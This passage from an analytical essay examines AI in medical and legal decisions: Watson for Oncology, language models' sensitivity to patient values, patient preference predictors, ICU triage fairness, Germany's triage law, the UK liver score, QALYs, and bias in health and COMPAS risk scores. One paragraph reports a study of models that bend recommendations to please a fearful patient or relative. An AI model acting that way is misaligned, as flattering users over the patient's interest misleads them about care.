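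IBM advertised a different measure, agreement with oncologists. In a study in India, Watson's recommendations matched the oncologists' choices in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases, and a study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall. Di Nucci and colleagues note that both studies counted a match if the doctors' choice was anywhere in the green or amber groups, that IBM funded the first study, and that some of the second study's authors worked for IBM. Even perfect agreement in unbiased studies would not answer McDougall's objection, because the doctors' choices and Watson's recommendations could match while both gave too little weight to comfort.

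In July 2018, STAT News reported that Watson had recommended unsafe and incorrect treatments, a more basic failure than the one McDougall described. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022, before experience with Watson could settle the argument.

### What current models do with a stated preference

A doctor who uses a language model today can type in what the patient wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much this changes the recommendations of four models. The two cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology, came from notes on patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Basu added either one of 12 statements of the patient's preferences, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or no statement. Each model gave a recommendation and scored it from 1 (most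 conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so a hospital's choice of model may affect how its advice weighs risk. When the patient did state a preference, every answer acknowledged it, but the average score moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. The paper also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit its own index. The share of scores that moved in the expected direction ranged from 62.5% for Gemini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

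Basu concludes that a reassuring mention of the patient's values can hide a recommendation that has hardly changed. That is a real danger, but small shifts do not prove it. For the patient who counts harm as 2, a perfect system would acknowledge the preference and recommend the same treatment as before. A model that starts at 2.0 can also become only one point more conservative. Telling insensitivity from a correct answer would require working out how far each recommendation should have moved. The experiment is best read as a pilot, as Basu says, since it has two cases, one run of each and scores that the models assigned to themselves.

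Basu also used one case to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to do better. Making it list the patient's values first did not help. Making it score each option against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or one more statement out of eight.

Some choices depend almost entirely on the model's default values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 50 cases to 12 models, ten times each, and compared their answers with those of a panel of physicians. In one case, parents ask for all life-sustaining treatment for a baby in intensive care. The options are to insert a central line and continue ventilation, or to remove the breathing tube that day and provide comfort care. Even a perfect forecast of the baby's chances would not be enough to decide between them.

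A model can also be too accommodating. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test in which the user, either the patient or the patient's adult child, asks for the worse of two options, sometimes while expressing fear or guilt. Under McDougall's proposal, a system would adjust B and H to the patient. But it should not adjust p to please anyone, and a daughter's guilt does not show what her father would find unbearable.

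### Patients who cannot say what they want

An unconscious patient cannot supply B and H, so in many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide by substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if able to, and a moral claim, that this is the right choice. Relatives often get the factual question wrong. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, the usual reference, found that they were right about 68% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if chance means a coin toss.

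Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions each. About 80 would be about the person, including age, education, religion and experience of illness. Others would describe treatments by their burden, the condition the patient could expect to be in afterwards, and how likely and how lasting that condition would be, in effect asking people for their thresholds. A statistical model would then relate people's characteristics to their answers. If a 57-year-old woman with a college education were unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, the model would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she would want. Doctors and relatives would use the predictor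 only when the patient's wishes and best clinical interests were both unclear.

A model based on population data may be wrong about a patient who is unlike her group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further, on material such as one person's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Its example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. A population model might predict that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it. The personalised predictor, or P4, would also estimate how certain she was and how much she would want her family involved.

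For years people argued about predictors without having one to test. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications and found that only one was based on empirical research. There are now some results:

- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three of its models did better than the participants' own partners.
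- Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed GPT-4 some of a person's choices between hypothetical treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.
- The National University of Singapore's project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from their answers to scenarios.

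The first two results are about the same as the 68% for relatives, and the Swiss study has the advantage of a direct comparison with partners. But accuracy alone can make a predictor look better than it is. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a predictor that always answers yes is right 65% of the time. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

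The Singapore figure is harder to compare, because its participants were conscious and taking part. The system also points out tensions and inconsistencies in what they say they value, which could lead some of them to change their minds. That may be a benefit if it makes them think, but some of the agreement would then come from people moving towards the system. All these tests also use hypothetical choices, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Neither a spouse nor a predictor that relies on old answers can anticipate those changes. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest also testing predictors on people who are about to lose capacity, by comparing predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly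 beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. They had not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own proposal.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks better accuracy would not make a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) worthwhile. The family can read the patient's emails if they contain good evidence of what the patient would want, and otherwise the model can only present what people in general want as if it were personal. The point about missing evidence seems right, and the problem is worse for patients whose wishes nobody recorded. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. But the suggestion that families can read the emails themselves overlooks that a family in an intensive care unit cannot read 20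 years of them. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites a message from 1990 in which the patient, writing about a friend's father after a stroke, said they would never want to be kept alive like that. Finding and quoting such a message would be very useful, but a search tool could do it without simulating the patient.

### Whether a correct guess respects autonomy

Whether following a correct prediction respects a patient's autonomy depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German physicians, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy is sovereignty, patients must weigh the options and decide for themselves, so neither a prediction nor a relative's guess contributes to it. If autonomy is authenticity, the treatment should fit the patient's preferences, so a more accurate prediction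 is an improvement.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, links population predictors to a puzzle about legal evidence. If a company runs 80% of the buses in a town and a bus hits a pedestrian, there is an 80% chance that the bus was the company's, but most people think a court should not hold the company liable on that ground alone. Likewise, the fact that 80% of similar women would refuse tube feeding does not seem to be about this woman. The comparison is limited because a court without specific evidence can dismiss the claim, while a hospital has no neutral option. Continuing to feed her and stopping are both decisions about her life. If the 80% is the best evidence available, ignoring it makes the wrong decision more likely.

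This objection applies much less to a personalised predictor, which uses evidence from the patient's own life. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, objected that such a predictor still could not understand the reasoning behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to understand it either. A son who remembers his mother saying she would refuse a ventilator can report that accurately without knowing why.

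Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that no prediction can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost the capacity to decide, though predictors may still be useful for honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives. He argues that if matching a patient's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the patient would probably approve. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, answer that a competent patient's current choice clearly takes priority over anything inferred about them, but that when no such choice is possible, following the values the person held while competent respects their former autonomy better than relying only on other people's view of their best interests. They add that Annoni's standard would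 also count against advance directives, which cannot specify every situation in which doctors must apply them.

Both sides seem partly right. A patient's choice gives permission as well as evidence of what they want, and a prediction can replace only the evidence. Even if the hospital in the secret sepsis trial had predicted with 95% accuracy which patients would agree, it would still have had to ask them. An unconscious patient cannot give permission, so relying on a predictor takes no more from them than relying on a relative's guess. The danger is to patients who are drowsy, confused or slow to communicate but could decide if somebody took the time to help them, because a quick and accurate predictor would make it tempting to skip that help.

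Some people also care about how others work out their wishes, and might object to a model trained on their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary and let people choose its sources. Some patients may not want to leave the decision to their family either. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what the patient wants.

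### Refusing the option that every measure favours

Suppose instead that the patient at 20% risk puts the benefit at 9 and the harm at 1, as the doctor does, but still refuses treatment. They understand that it is cheap, that it would probably give them a longer and more comfortable life, and that it is the better choice by their own figures.

The doctor has good reason to ask why. The patient may have misunderstood the risk or be under pressure from a relative, or the figures may have left out something important. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, for example, do so because they believe that accepting blood is forbidden. They usually want to live and do not expect the needle to hurt much. The prohibition is better understood as a side constraint that the patient observes, although one could represent it as an enormous H.

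If the patient is competent and informed, the doctor must accept the refusal even without a satisfying explanation. The refusal here withholds permission rather than correcting the objective, which by assumption was already right. It limits what the doctor may do in the same way as the duty to ask for consent in the sepsis trial. Treating the bad choice itself as proof of incompetence would be circular, since patients would then have a right to refuse only when the doctor agreed with them. Earp, Demaree-Cotton and Savulescu argued in 2022 that an apparently harmful refusal should not be decisive in judging capacity.

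Under this rule, if 100 such patients refuse treatment, together they lose 100 units by their own reckoning, and some may die of an illness that treatment would have cured. Consequentialists can still defend the rule as they would a strict rule about consent, because doctors who override refusals will often be wrong about which ones are mistakes. Kantians can accept it without predicting how often doctors would be wrong.

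The right to refuse treatment is also narrower than a right to choose it. A patient who refuses an operation asks only to be left alone, but one who demands an operation needs a surgeon's time and an operating theatre. The surgeon may decline if the operation is very unlikely to help, however much the patient values the small chance that it might.

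## Ranking patients for scarce care

A patient's values can show what is best for that patient, but not who should get the last intensive care bed, since everyone competing for it may value it just as highly. When there is too little treatment for everyone who needs it, someone has to compare the patients. Doctors call this comparison triage.

A hospital that wants to maximise total benefit estimates each patient's benefit by subtracting their expected outcome without treatment from their expected outcome with it. It then treats patients in descending order of benefit per unit of the scarce resource until the resource runs out. For beds, the benefit is usually a higher chance of survival, and for organs it is often extra years of life. For a budget, the measure is health gained per pound or dollar.

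A patient with a 95% chance of survival in intensive care and a 90% chance on an ordinary ward gains 5 percentage points from the intensive care bed. A patient with chances of 50% and 5% gains 45 points. Ranking patients by this gain puts the second patient first, even though that patient is much more likely to die.

### Ten beds for twenty patients

Suppose a hospital has ten beds and twenty patients who will all die without one. Ten patients have an 80% chance of survival if treated. The other ten are disabled and have a 60% chance. Giving every bed to the first group saves 8 people on average, the most any allocation can, but all the disabled patients die. If the hospital instead reserves five beds for each group and draws lots within each group, it saves 4 + 3 = 7 people on average.

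A disabled patient can accept the predictions and the arithmetic and still object to the first allocation. Their prospects with treatment are three quarters as good as the other patients', but they have no chance of getting a bed. The extra survivor is someone else, so the better total does not compensate the disabled patient. The hospital would turn them away in every shortage like this one, so the disadvantage would not even out over time.

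Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis gave a name to the cost of avoiding this in a 2011 paper, *The Price of Fairness*. The price is the share of the highest possible total that a fair allocation gives up:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair allocation) / highest total

For the equal split it is (8 − 7) / 8, or 12.5%. Other definitions of fairness give different values. The fractions of a bed in this table are averages over many lotteries.

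| Rule | Beds for patients at 80% | Beds for disabled patients at 60% | Expected survivors | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise survivors | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Reserve three beds for disabled patients, then maximise | 7 | 3 | 7.4 | 7.5% |
| Equal chance of a bed | 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 12.5% |
| Equal chance of surviving | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 14.3% |
| Worst prospects first | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 25% |

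Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis focused on two standards of fairness. An allocation is proportionally fair if no change to it would make the total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. The equal split meets this standard because moving one bed raises one group's expected survivors by 20% and lowers the other's by 20%. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, which here gives all twenty patients the same 34% chance of surviving.

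The best argument for maximising is that everyone might have agreed to it in advance. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to would have a 40% chance of surviving under the maximising rule and 35% under equal chances. But a person who has been disabled from birth was never in that position, and they would have no chance under the maximising rule and a 30% chance under equal chances.

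People who want to maximise must also choose whether to count lives or life-years. If the patients at 80% are 75 years old and would live another 10 years, each bed gives them 8 expected life-years. If the disabled patients are 30 and would live another 40 years, each bed gives them 24. The disabled patients would then get every bed if the hospital counted life-years and none if it counted lives. Losing 40 years seems worse than losing 10, but a hospital that counts life-years will tend to rank old people low in every shortage.

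The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that nobody suffers the combined loss of several people, and that one may toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving five. His argument also supports giving every patient an equal chance of a bed. This is hard to accept when one patient has a 1% chance of survival and another has 80%. A compromise is to weight a lottery by each patient's chance of survival. In the example, the patients at 80% would each have a 57% chance of a bed and the disabled patients 43%, which would save about 7.1 people on average.

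Others would favour the worst off, but they need to say in what respect, since all twenty patients will die without a bed. The worst off could be those with the poorest prospects, those who have lived the fewest years or those who have had the hardest lives, and these may be different people. A contractualist who compares individual losses would not obviously favour equal chances either. Compared with maximising, equal chances lower the survival chance of each patient at 80% by 40 percentage points and raise that of each disabled patient by only 30, so the case for equal chances has to rest on how bad it is to have no chance at all.

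One plausible view is that dignity limits the reasons for which a hospital may rank one patient below another. Officials can then calculate how many lives would be lost by respecting that limit, without using the result to decide whether to respect it. This view is more plausible than two alternatives. If dignity only determines how large a loss is acceptable, it is one more weight in the calculation. A hospital willing to give up 12.5% of survivors might refuse to give up 44%, which is what the equal split would require if the disabled patients' chance of survival were only 10%. If dignity forbids the calculation altogether, the hospital still has to allocate the beds, and the lottery still results in one fewer survivor on average.

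### Germany's triage rules

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took roughly this view during the COVID-19 pandemic. No statute said who should get a bed in a shortage, and doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from professional associations. Disabled people complained that these recommendations would put them at a disadvantage. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court agreed that the legislature had violated the constitution by failing to protect them. The court repeated the principle of the 2006 aviation judgment that dignity forbids weighing life against life, but held that this does not stop lawmakers from setting criteria for scarce treatment.

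They accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because it does not require judging what anyone's life is worth. They did not accept long-term survival, which would regularly put people with life-shortening disabilities at the back of the queue and would have hospitals maximise lifespans instead of asking who would survive the illness.

The judges worried about the predictions as well as the objective. The recommendations treated frailty as a sign of poor prospects and referred to a frailty scale designed for other purposes. Someone who needs help with daily life because of a disability could easily score as frail on it. Expert bodies told the court that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life and stereotype them unconsciously. The judges did not object to scales as such, because scales can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent.

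Suppose the disabled patients in the bed example really have an 85% chance, but doctors put it at 60%. A hospital that maximises on the doctors' estimates saves 8 people, while one that gives equal chances saves 8.25, so the fairer policy also saves more lives. A biased estimate can reverse a ranking but does not affect an equal lottery. If, however, 60% is the disabled patients' true chance of surviving the acute illness, the court's reasoning does not seem to stop the hospital from giving all ten beds to the other patients.

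The federal parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section applied when an infectious disease at least partly caused a shortage, and it made current, short-term survival the only criterion. Doctors were not to consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

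Section 5c also prohibited taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. In the example, this would make the result depend on who arrived first. The hospital would save 6 people if the disabled patients came on Monday and the others on Tuesday, but 8 if they came in the opposite order. So even a statute that ranked patients by their chance of survival limited what hospitals could do to maximise the number of survivors.

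Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The court declared it void in September 2025, in a decision published that November, with two of the eight judges dissenting. According to the Library of Congress, the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, and the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the subject belongs to the states. The judges did not decide whether the law's criteria were acceptable, so they did not fault its prediction or its objective. The duty to protect disabled people, which the court recognised in 2021, still stands.

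The states have not yet met that duty. In January 2026 the opposition Christian Democrats in Bremen proposed a motion, Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026), calling for a state law and an interim rule until common standards existed. In June the health ministers of all the states met in Hanover and agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a statute, according to the minutes, Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026). They also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can regulate the matter themselves or need a federal law.

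Disabled people's organisations want the new rules to go further in one respect. The Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, dated April 2026, accepts short-term survival as the test of whether a patient qualifies for a bed. But it would forbid doctors to rank patients who all have a real chance, so they could not prefer a patient with an 80% chance of survival to one with a 60% chance. The paper does not say how doctors should choose instead. A lottery would comply, but in the example it would save 12.5% fewer lives on average than ranking. First come, first served would comply too, but it favours people who live near a hospital or recognise their symptoms early.

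### The British liver score

Surgeons cannot split most donor livers between two adults, so whoever is ranked second for a liver usually has to wait for another. In the United Kingdom, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has done most of the ranking since 2018. Before then, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, each liver went to a transplant centre by geographical zone, and the centre chose a recipient by estimated need. The score combines a statistical model of survival on the waiting list with one of survival after a transplant. Priority thus moved from the patients in most need to those who would gain most. The stated aims in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* are more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

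The score counts survival only over the next five years, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of 1.2 years. A 65-year-old who would live for 2 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one gains 2.3 years, and so ranks higher. Over their whole lives, however, the younger patient might gain 30 years and the older one 12. Even if the five-year predictions for both patients were perfect, this ranking would not maximise life-years.

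AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The article calls this a severe bias and cites a study that found livers going to older patients instead of younger ones after the algorithm was introduced. That study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), also found that death rates became equal across ages and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell.

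So the score may have made the scheme fairer by the standard that patients of every age should face the same risk of death. But people who want to maximise life-years, or who think the young are worse off because they have had less life, have good reason to object. Life-years are also the scheme's first stated aim, and five-year survival is a poor proxy for them.

The revisions have mostly dealt with predictions. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that it updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that such formulas must be transparent enough for doctors and patients to understand. In May 2023, the service set to zero the effect of being a hospital inpatient in the models for patients without cancer. Such changes can make five-year predictions more accurate,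 but they do not address the objection that five years is too short.

The service has also given priority to people with acute-on-chronic liver failure, who become critically ill very suddenly and whom doctors had rarely considered for a transplant. The British Liver Trust reports that 42 of the 52 patients listed in a pilot received a liver, and 77% of those recipients were alive a year later. The other ten all died within 13 days. Maximising benefit may be enough to justify this priority, without special concern for the worst off. A patient who would otherwise die within a fortnight gains a great deal from a transplant that will probably let them live for at least a year. The earlier practice failed patients whom a benefit rule should have helped.

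### Quality-adjusted life-years and disability

Insurers and public health services have to compare treatments for different illnesses, and many use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness or disability counts as less. Suppose an insurer pays up to $100,000 per QALY, and a drug costing $800,000 gives dying patients ten more years. If those years are in full health, the drug produces 10 QALYs at $80,000 each, and the insurer pays. Now suppose the patients have a disability that the drug isn't meant to treat, and each year with it counts as 0.6. The same ten years then produce 6 QALYs at about $133,000 each, and the insurer refuses to pay for the drug because of the patients' disability.

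Critics in the United States call this discrimination. Disability Scoop's *Congress Weighs Strengthening Health Care Protections For People With Disabilities* quotes a 2019 report in which the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, objected that QALYs reduce the value of a year of life according to how much others perceive a disability to harm its quality. This raises a measurement problem, because researchers often get the weights by asking the general public to imagine a condition, and people who live with it may rate their lives much higher.

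Using disabled people's own ratings would help, but it would also lower the measured value of treating their disabilities. If they rate their lives at 0.95, a drug that extends life is worth nearly as much for them as for anyone else. But a drug that removes the disability adds only 0.05 QALYs a year, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. Even a perfectly accurate weight below 1 makes saving a disabled person's life count for less, so that part of the dispute is about what the ranking should maximize. A German hospital that ranked patients for beds by QALYs would struggle to defend itself under the 2021 ruling.

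Defenders of the QALY worry about what would replace it. Stanford Health Policy's *QALY Ban Could Harm People with Disabilities and Chronic Illness* presents a commentary by Robert Kaplan, Peter Neumann, Joshua Salomon and Marthe Gold, who argue that a ban would make it harder to evaluate treatments. For example, a drug that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years without extending their life adds 2 QALYs but no life-years, so an insurer that counted only life-years would give it no value.

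A compromise is to count improvements in quality of life as the QALY does, but give every added year of life the same value for everyone. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, publishes such a measure alongside the QALY. Under this measure, the first drug has the same value for disabled patients as for others, and the second keeps its value. But if two drugs each add ten years and one leaves patients in constant pain, the added years count equally, although any patient would prefer the other drug.

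American law restricts the use of QALYs but does not ban them everywhere. According to an opinion piece in Roll Call, the federal government told states in 1992 that using QALYs in coverage decisions would violate disability law. In 2010 Congress restricted their use in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. A federal rule of May 2024 is close to the compromise. It forbids organisations that receive federal health funds from denying care using a measure that discounts extra years of life because of disability.

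Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reported that the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill in February 2024 to extend the ban to all federal health programmes, by 211 votes to 208 along party lines. Supporters pointed out in the debate that the 2020 Democratic platform had also opposed denying disabled people coverage on the basis of QALYs. The bill did not become law, and supporters introduced a new version in June 2025. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action a year later.

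## Predictions that reproduce past injustice

If the doctors in the bed example underestimate the disabled patients' chance of survival, a better estimate is fairer and also saves more lives. But suppose the doctors' figure of 60% is correct, because other hospitals neglected these patients for years and left them in worse health. A hospital that ranks patients by their chance of survival will then save the most people and turn the disabled patients away because of the harm that neglect did to them.

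*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) draws the same distinction for data in general. Some injustices make the data false, as when sexist managers give good employees poor reviews and a company trains a hiring model on those reviews. Others change the facts that the data accurately record, as when underfunded schools leave children with fewer skills. Many real systems contain both problems. Correcting false data improves both accuracy and fairness, but refusing to act on a true pattern means losing some predictive accuracy.

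### Spending as a proxy for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records.

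At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of them had insurance, so the paper suggests other reasons for the gap, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

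The paper's best-known figure is that removing the gap in illness would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Changing the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict, had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile:

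| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share and captured about 40% more of the illness. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that only wanted to predict spending would see this as a loss. For a programme meant to help people with complex health needs, it was a gain in accuracy as well as fairness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. With the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. (Doctors who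 reviewed the referred patients had corrected only a small part of the gap.)

Even the better label measures how ill people are rather than how much the programme would help them. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most. If that is false, the relabelled model still optimises the wrong quantity.

### Arrests as a proxy for crime

American judges often consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. They want to know whether the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, but the data behind the score record arrests. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods would commit a crime. The police watch the first neighbourhood more closely and catch 20 of its 30 offenders, but only 10 of the 30 in the second. A model trained on arrests will put the average risk at 20% in the first and 10% in the second, although people in both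 offend at the same rate. Testing the model against arrest records won't reveal the error, because the records contain it too.

Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against blood tests, but courts have no equivalent record of undetected crimes. They can limit the data to arrests for violence, which should help if the police have less discretion over those, but they cannot tell how much bias remains. Some of the difference in arrest rates between groups may also reflect a real difference in offending, since unjust schooling and poverty can make crime more likely. Arrest data therefore probably contain both measurement bias and accurate evidence of the effects of injustice on people, in unknown proportions.

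### Calibration and equal error rates

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied a commercial risk score called COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had classified Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, a property researchers call calibration. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants who scored seven out of ten, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

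Suppose a score has two values, "high" for people with a 60% risk and "low" for people with a 20% risk, and is correct for both groups.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Low score | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Base rate (share who reoffend) | 40% | 30% |
| High scores among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
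| Low scores among those who do reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, yet harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as harmless people in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. The argument needs only a little algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who reoffend, and y the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal b, so

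b = b × x + (1 − b) × y

which rearranges to b = y / (1 − x + y). If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the fraction becomes 0/0, and that is a score that is never wrong. So unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one of the three conditions fails. This is true of a judge's private estimates as well as of software, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that near-equality does not escape it either.

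Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use. One option is to equalise false positive rates, the share of harmless people in each group who get high scores. If these rates differ, a harmless defendant in group A can naturally ask why people like them go to jail more often. But the rate also depends on who else is in the group. If the police arrested 60 more people from group A who posed no risk, and the court released them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 17% without making anyone better off.

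Calibrated risk scores can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk above 30%. In both racial groups, 20% reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants, those scored at 40%.

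The proof also takes the base rates as given. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) notes that the arrest rate in Broward County was nearly twice as high for Black people as for white people. If part of that gap reflects policing, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods, part of the conflict comes from the wrong label rather than a real difference in risk.

### What fairness constraints cost

If a court could not distinguish among the 50 people in group A with high scores, it would have to release about 29 of them to bring the group's false positive rate down to 14%. About 17 of those 29 would reoffend. The court would also be detaining people from group B who had the same 60% risk as the people it released from group A.

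Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the general form of this trade-off. They score a detention rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount, c, for the burden of detaining each person. The optimal rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. If detention rates or false positive rates must be equal for both races, the best rule generally sets a different risk threshold for each race, such as 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

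They then estimated the cost using 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained a new risk model and had every rule detain 30% of defendants. The comparison is with the single threshold that prevents the most violent crime:

| Constraint | Detainees who would go free under the single threshold | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
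| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

A 9% increase means that released defendants commit 109 violent crimes for every 100 they would otherwise have committed, so its importance depends on the original number. The researchers also had to use arrests to measure crime. If arrests overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, the constraints increase violent crime by less than the table suggests, and a constraint could even improve safety. The objective also leaves out long-term effects, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's family.

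### When the prediction is right

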